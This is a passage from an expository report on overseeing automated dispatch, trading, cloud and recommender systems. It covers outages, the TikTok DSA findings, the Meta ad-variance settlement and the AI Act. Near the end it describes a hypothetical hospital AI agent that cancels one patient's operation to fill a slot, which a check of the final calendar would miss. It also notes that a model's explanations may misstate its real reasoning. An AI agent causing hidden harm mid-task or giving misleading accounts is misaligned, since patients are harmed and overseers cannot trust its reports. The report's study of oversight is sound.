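These figures hold only if the fallback works. Suppose the service has never practised it, and there is an even chance that staff fall behind and every call takes five extra minutes instead of one. The expected delay on the fallback rises from 60 minutes an hour to 180, and halting for three hours now adds 3 × 180 + 90 = 630 minutes of expected delay. The service would do better to keep running software it knows to be faulty. On these figures, halting is worthwhile only if the fallback has less than a one in eight chance of failing, and a drill is the obvious way to check whether it does.

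Adding up minutes of delay ignores who is waiting. A ten-minute delay for someone whose heart has stopped can matter more than a one-minute delay for each of 60 callers. A service that considered this would halt the system sooner.

### Trading pauses after May 2010

Stock markets can pause with less disruption, since an order to buy shares can usually wait. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". An investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. According to the two American market regulators' joint report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m. The pressure to sell eased, more buyers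 appeared, and prices stabilised when trading resumed.

The selling program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so prices began to recover without anyone stopping the program. Slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the recovery to the pause. The timing suggests that the pause helped, although one event can't show whether prices would have recovered anyway.

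The markets for individual shares had no common pause. Nomura's *Flash Crash Retrospective* (2011) reports that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading, but other exchanges carried on and prices there became distorted. Many shares traded at close to zero. When several operators share the traffic, a halt by one may protect only the part it handles.

The SEC and the main exchanges responded to the flash crash of 6 May 2010 with a trial rule that paused trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that moved 10% within five minutes. Gordon (2010) reports in *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'* that about 30 of these stocks had fallen that far within five minutes that day. Nomura favoured "limit up-limit down", which constrains trading by blocking trades outside a price band. American exchanges introduced such bands in 2013.

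### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to Knight's routing software, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installed code for a new type of order on seven of Knight's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held old code, unused since 2003, which the new type of order switched on. The old code no longer kept track of how many shares it had traded, so it kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

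Most of the controls in the table could not have caught this error, or Knight had not set them up properly. Its input checks covered the customers' orders, which were fine. It had released the new code in stages, a few servers at a time, but the trading programme that used it did not open until 1 August, so the earlier stages revealed nothing. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

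Knight also had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Reverting to an earlier version is a common fallback, but here the earlier version contained the fault, so those servers began to fail in the same way.

The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to the router. The positions grew by almost $150 million a minute on average, reaching about $6.65 billion. An automatic stop at the limit would have acted within seconds. It would have done little harm to the wider market, since the router handled only about 1% of American share trading.

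SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010 after the flash crash, already required automatic limits of this kind. A broker's controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, falls outside set price or size ranges, or looks like a duplicate. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

Knight's staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In that review, the staff mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first case under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC did not mention machine learning in its account of the fault.

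### Overrides in electricity dispatch

Electricity grids combine automatic dispatch with human control. Every few minutes, software looks for the cheapest combination of power stations that will meet demand without overloading the lines. Control-room staff can override it, for instance by ordering an extra station to run because they distrust a forecast. Such an order may prevent a blackout, but it also changes which companies earn money.

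In the United States, federal regulators require the organisations that run regional wholesale electricity markets to have a monitor independent of the market's managers. The monitor examines prices and companies' behaviour, publishes reports and refers suspected violations to the regulator. The control room can act within minutes, while the monitor has time to look for patterns across many decisions. Courier dispatch has no obvious equivalent.

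### Two outages in 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, and Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, suffered major outages in late 2025 and published detailed accounts of them. Only Cloudflare's outage involved machine learning, and the model did not cause the fault. The times in the table run from the start of each outage and come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* and Cloudflare (2025).

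| | AWS, 19–20 October | Cloudflare, 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Engineers began work at once | 3 minutes |
| Cause identified | 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Faulty data replaced | 2 hours 37 minutes | 3 hours 2 minutes |
| Full recovery | 14 hours 32 minutes | 5 hours 38 minutes |

The AWS fault was in the software that tells other programs where to find DynamoDB, a database service. One program regularly draws up a plan for spreading requests across machines, and three copies of another program apply the plans. On 19 October, one unusually slow copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a faster copy installed a much newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. The faster copy then deleted outdated plans, including the one now in use, which left DynamoDB's regional address empty. No copy could apply a new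 plan after that, so engineers had to repair the address by hand.

AWS's input check ran only once, too early to catch the problem. The disruption lasted almost 12 more hours after the address was repaired. The software that manages AWS's servers had lost its connections to many of them, and it tried to restore so many at once that attempts expired before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted selected machines.

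A safeguard then caused more trouble by taking healthy capacity out of service. Its automatic health checks failed some working machines because network settings for new servers had not arrived yet. Engineers restored the capacity by switching off the automatic response. AWS has since said it will limit how much capacity this safeguard can remove, which amounts to a rate limit on an automatic halt. It also switched off the faulty address software worldwide until it could fix the fault.

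For almost three hours that night, customers could not open or update support cases. The support site had moved to another region as planned, but a faulty account check blocked legitimate users. An outage can thus cut off the channel people would use to complain about it.

Cloudflare's model scores every request for how likely it is to come from a bot, and website owners can use the score to block bots. The model depends on a file listing the traits it uses, which Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes to keep up with new attacks. On 18 November, a change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates, increasing the number of traits listed from about 60 to more than 200. This exceeded a fixed limit, and Cloudflare's newer traffic software crashed and showed visitors error pages.

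The older software kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. An automatic halt triggered by error pages would have missed this failure, because the older software produced no error pages.

Diagnosis took longer than detection because the fault was intermittent. Cloudflare had updated only part of the database, so good and bad files alternated at first. Staff suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which runs on separate systems, happened to fail at the same time. Once they stopped distributing new files, they restored most traffic within six minutes because they had an earlier file that they knew worked. A backlog of login attempts then slowed Cloudflare's customer dashboard for about 50 minutes, and staff finished restarting the remaining malfunctioning services at 17:06 UTC.

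### When the off switch fails

A kill switch triggered another Cloudflare outage on 5 December, when engineers used it to turn off an internal testing tool that had no effect on customers. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff followed the procedure and had used the switch successfully before, but never on this type of rule. The software skipped the rule correctly, then crashed when it looked for the rule's results. Customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic were offline for around 25 minutes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the company as harmed by a system designed to improve reliability.

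The ambulance example has the same weakness, but Cloudflare had even less reason to take the risk, because continuing would have harmed nobody. The change also reached every server within seconds because the system that distributed it did not release changes in stages.

By May 2026 Cloudflare had finished a programme of repairs. It now releases most internal configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback. If its software can't read a new file, the software keeps using the last good one. If no good file is available, the software either lets traffic through with fewer checks or blocks it, whichever Cloudflare judged less harmful for that service. In April more than 200 staff practised the emergency procedures together.

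Cloudflare says a repeat of November's fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. That is plausible, but it is the company's own assessment. Cloudflare also reported that its repair programme caused another outage in February 2026, through a change intended to replace a risky manual process with a safer automated one.

When a system fails, choosing whether to let everything through or block everything is partly a value judgment. If a benefits office's fraud-detection software fails, paying everyone may give money to some fraudsters, while paying nobody leaves honest claimants without money. The engineer who writes the error-handling code may make that choice unless managers make it first.

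### An AI-designed rule that people can read

Operators also replace working systems with better ones, and can choose how easy the new system will be to understand. Google DeepMind (2025) described AlphaEvolve, an AI coding agent that writes programs, tests them and improves the best ones. AlphaEvolve designed a rule that decides where computing jobs run in Google's data centres. By May 2025 Google had used the rule for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Google listed interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment as advantages of the rule's readable code.

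The rule is short enough to work out by hand. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the highest score wins. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 10 cores and 40 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.2 and the score is −2.4. Machine B has 4 cores and 80 gigabytes free, so c is 0.5, m is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. The job goes to A. On B it would have left 72 gigabytes of memory with only 2 cores to use it, and much of that memory might have gone to waste.

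Google's scheduler first excludes machines that can't run the job, and the new rule only ranks the rest. A poor score may therefore waste capacity, but it can't send a job to a machine that lacks room for it. Google tested the rule in a simulator on data it had not used to design the rule, then confirmed the gain after release. It preferred the rule to a model trained by reinforcement learning because the rule performed better and was easier to read, though the evidence comes entirely from Google.

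Readable code is easier to repair, but it can still fail, as it did at Knight, AWS and Cloudflare. An engineer can use Google's formula to predict where one job will go, but not what will happen if eight servers run different versions of it, or what the combined effect of millions of placements will be. Engineers can also explain what each term does, but this exact formula was chosen largely because it did best in the tests.

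Learned models have an advantage where no short formula fits the facts, as when predicting when a kitchen will finish a meal. An operator can use a learned model for the estimate and a readable rule for the decision, with constraints on both. Even a much improved model may need a fallback. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent helped a learned model find feasible solutions to an electricity-grid problem in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. A grid operator would still need another method for the remaining cases.

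Readable rules can also go out of date. *Optimization Problem Solving Can Transition to Evolutionary Agentic Workflows* (2025) used AI to develop a similar placement rule from Huawei Cloud's records, and warns that a given rule can't always be efficient even when the pattern of requests is fairly stable. Developing the rule took roughly seven to ten hours, in 200 to 300 rounds of about two minutes each. An operator could therefore replace its rule every week, but someone would have to read and test each new version to avoid losing much of the advantage that readable rules have over a learned model.

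## Legal duties on a system's objective and results

An operator that can change its rule every week will usually keep the version that best serves its own objective. Lawmakers who want a different result have to regulate the whole system, because ordering the operator to correct one decision doesn't change the system's objective. This is system-level oversight, which means supervising a system's objective, constraints and aggregate outcomes (patterns over many decisions) rather than individual decisions.

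### Process, design and result

A process duty requires the operator to do certain work, such as assessing risks or keeping records. A design duty requires a change to the system, for example to an input or the objective. A result duty sets a limit on what the system produces, such as a maximum gap between two groups, and lets the operator decide how to stay within it.

If a city finds that couriers in one district wait much longer for orders than couriers elsewhere, it could impose any of these rules on the delivery company.

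| Duty | Rule | What the city needs to know | What the company could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Measure waits in every district each year and keep the figures | Whether the company did the work, and what a competent study would have found | Report the gap accurately and leave it alone |
| Design | Stop using a district's past sales to predict demand | How that input affects waits, and what would happen without it | Get the same effect from another input |
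| Result | Keep average waits in any two districts within five minutes of each other | Every courier's waits, and how large a gap is acceptable | Lengthen waits in the better district |

Process duties are the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can often work from documents. Enforcing design duties takes much more knowledge. Even DoorDash's data scientists had to test a change to find out what it would do, and a regulator would usually know less than they did. A result duty can be enforced without anyone outside the company understanding the software, as long as the records are complete and honest.

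Many laws combine these types of duty. The Platform Work Directive, for instance, requires platforms to evaluate their software and sometimes change it. Product liability law instead compensates people after a defect has harmed them.

### The Digital Services Act

The DSA relies mainly on process and design duties. Under Article 27, online platforms, except those run by small companies, must state in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use, why some matter more than others, and any options users have for changing them. A teenager could learn from these terms that viewing time counts for more than likes, but not how many other teenagers are seeing the same kind of video.

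Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to the largest platforms and search engines, the same ones covered by researchers' right to data. Article 34 requires these companies to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights, elections, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. Companies must consider how their recommenders contribute to each risk, and keep the assessment's supporting documents for at least three years.

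Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. It lists testing and adapting recommender systems as one possible measure. This is a very general design duty, since the company chooses what to change and the regulator judges whether the change was enough.

Article 38 requires a platform to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. An inspector can check this by opening the app. The option changes the ranking only for people who choose it.

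### The findings on TikTok's For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the DSA. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the alleged breaches concern Article 34, on assessing risks, and Article 35, on reducing them.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission believes that endless exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially in children and vulnerable adults.

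Investigators deliberately looked at videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). A moderator reviewing these videos one at a time would find nothing to remove, because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of them in a row.

The Commission's first complaint is that TikTok did not properly assess how its algorithm could draw people into such sequences. Officials acknowledged that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of the problems. The process duty therefore had some effect, because TikTok could not easily claim to be unaware of those problems. In the Commission's view, the company then failed to analyse them well enough or to set suitable safeguards.

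The second complaint is that TikTok's existing safeguards do not work. The company tries to mix other subjects into the feed, but the Commission found that this did not reduce repetition enough. Refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*, the Commission's explanation is that the algorithm puts more weight on viewing time than on users' express choices. Lingering over one diet video therefore counts for more than tapping "not interested" on another.

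The Commission wants TikTok to change the design of the feed. Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) lists the changes it suggested:

- Rely more on what users say they want.
- Switch off viewing time as a signal for recommendations.
- Make the user controls easier to find and use.
- Test the algorithm regularly.

Switching off viewing time would stop the feed from showing people more of whatever they watch, even when it makes them unhappy, but that might not be enough. If TikTok continued to test rival versions of the feed and keep the one that held people longest, viewing time would still influence the ranking without being part of the formula, as in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues on hidden incentives. Stated preferences can also lead to repetition, since a teenager with an eating disorder may search for diet videos. Regular testing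 could reveal both problems if the tests counted how often similar videos recur. None of the suggested changes sets a numerical limit on this repetition, so the remedy concerns the feed's design more than its results.

Investigators built the case by obtaining TikTok's internal documents and data and analysing about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official told journalists that they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". They plausibly didn't need it to show that a feed repeats itself, but predicting what a different formula would do is harder. The Commission has not published evidence that its suggested changes would improve anyone's health.

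TikTok rejects the Commission's findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). The company says it gives users direct control over what they see. It can now examine the evidence and reply.

This was the third set of findings against TikTok in 2026. In February the Commission objected to its "addictive design", including endless scrolling and autoplay. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports that TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use in its risk assessment, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok called that account "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*.

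On 24 July, the European Commission issued findings on TikTok letting children make their accounts public. It said that TikTok should stop recommending children's own videos to other users through the For You feed, which would constrain the feed's ranking. Also in July, the Commission told Meta to change the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram.

None of these findings from 2026 is final. The Commission could fine TikTok's owner, ByteDance, up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but no fine is expected before 2027, according to AsiaOne's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026). The investigation began in February 2024. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) reports five sets of preliminary findings since then and criticises the lack of far-reaching consequences for the company. The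 company did make binding commitments on advertising transparency in December 2025, which closed that part of the case.

Dittmer (2026) argues in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* that reform needs binding rules on design. The Commission proposed such a rule in September 2026. Its KIDS Act would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. The regulator would then not have to prove the same point against each platform. But the word "solely" leaves a large loophole, because a platform could comply by adding one stated preference to a formula that viewing time still dominates.

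### Meta's housing adverts

A US settlement with Meta is an example of a legal duty on a system's results. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued the company under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing, and settled the case the same day. The department alleged that Meta's software relied partly on race, sex and other protected characteristics to choose who saw a housing advert. For example, if an advertiser aimed an advert at everyone in a city, Meta's ranking might show it mostly to white people.

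Meta agreed to pay $115,054, the largest penalty the law allowed, and to withdraw a tool that helped advertisers find people similar to their existing customers. It also had to build software that would reduce the difference between the group of people who matched an advertiser's targeting choices and the group to whom Meta showed the advert.

The measure of that difference, the variance, is half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the two audiences:

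variance = ½ Σ |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|.

Suppose three ethnic groups make up 60%, 25% and 15% of an advert's eligible audience, but account for 70%, 20% and 10% of the times Meta showed it. The gaps are 10, 5 and 5 percentage points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10%. This means that one viewing in ten would have to go to someone from a different group for the actual audience to match the eligible one.

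In January 2023 the department and Meta agreed on targets. By the end of that year, the variance by sex had to be 10% or less for 91.7% of the housing adverts covered, and the variance by estimated race or ethnicity had to be 10% or less for 81% of them. Meta doesn't ask American users for their race, so it estimated the racial and ethnic make-up of each audience from surnames and neighbourhoods.

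Once enough people have seen an advert, Meta's Variance Reduction System compares them with the audience eligible to see it. If the two groups differ, the system uses reinforcement learning to adjust how strongly the advert competes for further viewings. Meta says that the system works from totals and has no access to any individual's race or sex. Meituan's dispatch software similarly raises the weight on an aim that it has missed, but in Meta's case a government negotiated the target.

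An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the figures, and a federal court could settle disputes about what Meta had to disclose. Guidehouse reported early on that Meta had met its targets, so the government didn't have to decide which part of the ranking had caused the skew or how to fix it.

The court's oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to keep the variance low, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. Another such agreement looks unlikely for now, because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral policies with unequal effects.

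### High-risk systems under the AI Act

Of these laws, the EU's AI Act applies most broadly to allocation and routing. Its Annex III lists the uses classed as high-risk, several of which concern systems like those that dispatch couriers or ambulances.

| System | Is it high-risk? |
|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch | Yes, if the AI sorts emergency calls, sends crews or decides who comes first |
| Emergency patient triage | Yes |
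| Public benefits and services, including health care | Yes, if a public authority uses the AI to judge who is eligible |
| Courier dispatch | Yes, if the AI assigns tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits |
| Electricity, water, gas, heating, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure | Only if the AI is a safety component |
| Social media feed | Not listed |

Courier dispatch software that uses each courier's past refusals to predict their chance of accepting an order probably falls within the list, because it relies on individual behaviour. A company that matched orders only by distance would have a better case that its software falls outside the list. Software that cuts the cost of running a power grid may not be a safety component, even though millions of people depend on the grid. The law also makes an exception for AI that poses no significant risk, for instance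 because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but this doesn't cover listed systems that profile people.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, design the system to keep logs, and enable human oversight. If a system continues to learn after release, they must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs become its future inputs, which addresses the runaway loop in predictive policing. Suppliers must declare how accurate a system is, but the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. A dispatch company could therefore meet all these duties and still have no numerical limit on its couriers' waiting times.

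The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment, postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It
 postponed those for AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as lifts, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. In general, the duties apply to a system already in service by then only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities must eventually bring theirs into line even without such a change. This may give an operator a reason to postpone a major improvement, since infrastructure often stays in service for many years.

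### Gaming the measure

A company may meet a numerical limit without helping the people the limit was meant to protect. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta's system did reduce variance, but that the settlement's terms allowed several ways of doing so that would not improve anyone's access to housing.

Suppose women are half the eligible audience, but Meta shows an advert 7,000 times to men and 3,000 times to women. The variance is 20%. Meta could reduce it to zero by removing 4,000 of the men's viewings, without showing the advert to any more women. It could also reduce the variance by showing the advert repeatedly to the same few women, because the settlement counted viewings instead of people. The targets also allowed a racial or ethnic gap of any size in 19% of the adverts covered.

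In tests with real adverts, Imana and colleagues found that Meta's system raised the cost of reaching each person, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. They also designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The extra cost therefore came from how Meta chose to comply, and a better-drafted limit might have prevented it. The settlement could have counted individuals and set a minimum number of people reached in each group, alongside the maximum gap.

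A regulator can also make gaming harder by hiding its tests. Commission officials said they kept their methods for testing TikTok secret for this reason. Complete secrecy would be unfair to a company that wanted to comply but didn't know what to aim for. But the regulator could publish the limit and keep only the sample secret, as police do when they post a speed limit but don't announce where they will check it. The work by Imana and colleagues is encouraging for this approach because it used only tools available to any advertiser and needed no data from Meta.

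### Disagreement about the target

A limit also needs a definition of fairness, and people disagree about that. The Meta settlement measured fairness against the audience the advertiser had chosen. If a landlord aimed an advert only at people in a mostly white suburb, Meta could match that audience and still show the advert to very few Black families. Someone who wanted every group in the region to have an equal chance of seeing the advert would say the settlement used the wrong standard.

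Suppose an ambulance service receives 900 calls a day in a city, where an ambulance takes 6 minutes on average to arrive, and 100 in the countryside, where it takes 14. One extra ambulance could cut the average to 5 minutes in the city or to 10 in the countryside. Placing it in the city would save 900 minutes of waiting a day, and placing it in the countryside would save 400, so software that minimises total waiting would choose the city. The gap between the two averages would then be 9 minutes. A rule that limited the gap to 6 minutes would require placing the ambulance in the countryside. This would reduce the gap to 4 minutes, but total waiting would be 500 minutes a day higher than if the ambulance were in the city.

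Statistics can't show which arrangement is fairer. If the law sets no limit, software that minimises total waiting time will favour the city, and the engineer who writes its objective will have made that choice instead of an elected body deciding openly. People can agree to rule out an extreme distribution without agreeing on the ideal one. A councillor who cares most about total waiting time might still accept a 10-minute limit on the gap, which leaves the operator free to use the ambulance in the city.

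This reply works less well when reasonable people disagree about which groups to compare. In the UK's liver scheme, offering livers equally across age groups would conflict with giving priority to the patients most likely to die soon. Limiting the gap in offers between age groups could cause deaths if the gap reflected urgency, so a duty to measure and explain the gap would be a safer first step.

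### Tracing harm to the ranking

The remaining objection is that nobody can show the ranking caused the harm. An unhappy teenager may watch sad videos because they are already unhappy, and might have found them without a recommender. If so, a company could have to pay for a harm it did not cause.

There are two links to prove, one from the ranking to what people see and another from what they see to their health. The first is much easier to prove because researchers can hold everything else fixed. Before the settlement, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought Facebook adverts with the same targeting and budgets (*Discrimination through Optimization*, 2019). They found that adverts for different jobs and homes reached audiences that differed sharply by race and sex, which the advertiser's targeting could not explain. A limit on who sees an advert requires proof of only the first link, because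 unequal access to housing offers is itself the harm that the law is meant to prevent.

The case against TikTok depends on both links. The Commission can measure how often the feed repeats a subject, but it has to rely on research and expert opinion for the effect on mental health. Martin recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review that could be relevant. According to the report, TikTok had design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. An American 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 was in that group. If TikTok chose the group at random, its records could show whether the changes reduced exposure and perhaps whether they improved users' average well-being, but not what would have happened to him if he had received them.

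The law can also require precautions before anyone proves the second link. Article 34 is about risk, so the Commission doesn't have to show that the feed made a particular person ill. This also gives a company that holds the best evidence less to gain by not looking at it. A fixed numerical limit on a feed would need stronger evidence, since it would restrict what is shown to many people who come to no harm. Nobody has yet published a threshold above which repetition of sad or diet-related videos becomes dangerous. Regulators could begin by requiring platforms to measure repetition and test the effects of changing it, and set a limit only if those tests show where one would help.

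## How overseeing these systems differs from overseeing AI agents

Regulators can count how often a feed repeats a subject because the feed does the same job billions of times. An AI agent may carry out a task that nobody has given it before, so methods that work on a feed may fail on an agent. Researchers often confuse the two. Rystrøm and colleagues reviewed 91 widely cited papers on AI in government and found that 31% justified their work with a different type of system from the one they studied.

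### Six questions

Suppose a hospital runs two systems. One ranks the patients waiting for surgery, and the other is an agent that fills cancelled slots by checking the calendar, messaging patients and rebooking staff.

| Question | Ranking of the waiting list | Agent that fills cancelled slots |
|---|---|---|
| What does someone have to oversee? | The objective, the constraints and the pattern of waits | The agent's steps and what it has permission to do |
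| What record does it leave? | Everyone's data and scores, and the version of the formula | Messages, changes to the calendar and any reasoning the model wrote down |
| How does anyone notice harm? | By comparing waits across groups of patients | A patient arrives for an operation that the agent cancelled |
| What can the hospital test before release? | The new formula on old waiting lists | Practice tasks, which cover only some of the steps the agent might take |
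| What does stopping it cost? | Surgeons need another way to choose the next patient | Some slots stay empty, and staff must sort out half-finished bookings |
| Who is liable? | The hospital, perhaps with its supplier | The same, once someone has established whose agent it was |

The ranking is easier to test, because the hospital can run last year's lists through a new formula and see who would have moved up or down, though this wouldn't show how doctors might change their referrals in response. The agent is easier to stop, because staff can fill empty slots by phone instead. The two systems differ least on liability, because the hospital chose to use both.

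### Why agents might be harder to oversee

An agent chooses its own steps, so a check of the final result can miss harm done along the way. The hospital's agent might bring one patient in early by canceling another patient's operation to free the surgeon. A manager who checked only the final calendar would see no gaps and approve it.

For this reason, Rystrøm and colleagues argue that oversight of agents has to cover the whole process instead of single decisions, and that someone must be able to monitor an agent and intervene while it is working. They also say that no existing evaluation accurately measures how well agents handle administrative tasks, so the hospital couldn't rely on a published test score. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that the important event may happen in a subtask the agent passes to another company's software.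 The supervisor may then see only the final output, while the other company holds the logs.

Experts have trouble reviewing agents' work too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the result. They found code written by agents hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A test catches only the mistakes its author thought of, so relying on tests this way gives up much of the benefit of review. The researchers expect less experienced users to struggle more.

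Records are another problem. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) lists six things an investigator needs to reconstruct a decision: the information available, the logic, the threshold, signs of the decision's quality, any override, and reliable timing. It also counts how many of these each type of system records without extra equipment or software.

| Type of system | Items recorded automatically, out of six |
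|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 5 |
| Learned model combined with rules | 3 |
| Learned model with human reviewers | 1 |
| Group of agents that delegate work to one another | 0 |

Courier dispatch, which combines learned estimates with fixed constraints, would probably score about three. It would do better than a learned model with human reviewers because rules leave a clear record of which threshold applied and when the software had to refer a case to someone. In a group of AI agents, a decision may result from a long chain of delegated tasks, and the logs can record what each agent changed without recording what authorized the change.

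These scores are one independent researcher's judgment, based on a list he devised. They describe what a system records by default, and a company can add better logging. The zero doesn't apply to a single agent with a fixed set of tools, which the hospital's agent might be. Even for groups of agents, two of the six items are partly available, but Solozobov's stricter method counts them as missing.

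### Why infrastructure might be harder to oversee

An agent usually leaves messages and plans in ordinary language, whereas a ranking system gives each patient a number with no statement of its purpose. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a language model's explanation need not reflect the real basis for its output, so the agent's statements may be misleading, but they still give an investigator somewhere to start.

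The harm is also easier to miss. Solozobov gives the example of software that checks payments for fraud. Suppose it sends payments scoring 0.75 or more to a reviewer, and a fraudulent payment scores 0.72 because some of the customer's data is out of date. The payment goes through, nobody opens a case, and its record looks like that of an honest payment with the same score. An honest customer whose payment the software blocks can complain only if there is somewhere to complain to.

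Similarly, if the hospital's formula ranks a patient too low, the patient receives a later operation date that looks like any other. Nobody has a reason to investigate until someone compares many patients. By contrast, a patient whose operation is cancelled calls to complain the same day.

Infrastructure is also hard to stop, and a fault can affect everyone who depends on it. But the system makes the same kind of decision many times, which spreads the fault and also makes it easier to measure. A hospital with 10,000 patients on its list can detect a small difference in waits between two groups. It could learn much less from 10,000 agent tasks if each were different. The argument that infrastructure is harder to oversee is therefore strongest when nobody collects the figures, or when the only organisation that has them chooses not to examine them.

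### Whether the difficulty is the same

A third view is that both kinds of oversight are essentially ways of making organisations answer for what they do. Jenkins and colleagues, whose paper is based on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, note that EU law already gives duties to the suppliers and users of AI. Those duties are split among different laws and roles, so the task is to make them work across the supply chain instead of creating accountability from scratch.

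Their list of what an overseer needs is much like the one for human review: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. A hospital manager needs all four to oversee either kind of system.

This view is right about accountability, since the same manager can answer for both systems. It gives less guidance on understanding and control, because the manager needs different information about each system. If the hospital reviewed both systems monthly, it could find an unfair pattern in the waiting list, but it would learn about the cancelled operation weeks too late. Watching both step by step could catch the cancellation, but the hospital would miss the unfair pattern.

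### A claimed proof that accountability can become impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) claim in *The Accountability Horizon* to have proved that no organisation could fully answer this challenge if its AI were independent enough. Their theorem concerns people and software that influence one another in a loop, as when a doctor reads a program's advice and enters new findings, which change what the program advises next.

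The theorem sets four requirements for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

1. Only those who affected the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
2. Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could have foreseen the outcome.
3. At least one share must be large enough to matter.
4. The shares must add up to 100%.

It also needs a measure of how independent the software is. Take the share of a program's actions that come from its own choices instead of human guidance, and multiply it by the share of its beliefs that its supervisor can't infer. Let Λ be the lowest result for any program in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. If the loop has n members, their shares of responsibility add up to at most

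n × (1 − Λ).

If this total is below 1, the four requirements can't all be met. In a three-member loop with Λ = 0.7, each share is at most 30%, so the shares total at most 90% and at least 10% belongs to nobody. In such a loop, this happens when Λ exceeds two thirds. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the accountability horizon. The term's usual meaning, how far a firm can see along its supply chain, is unrelated.

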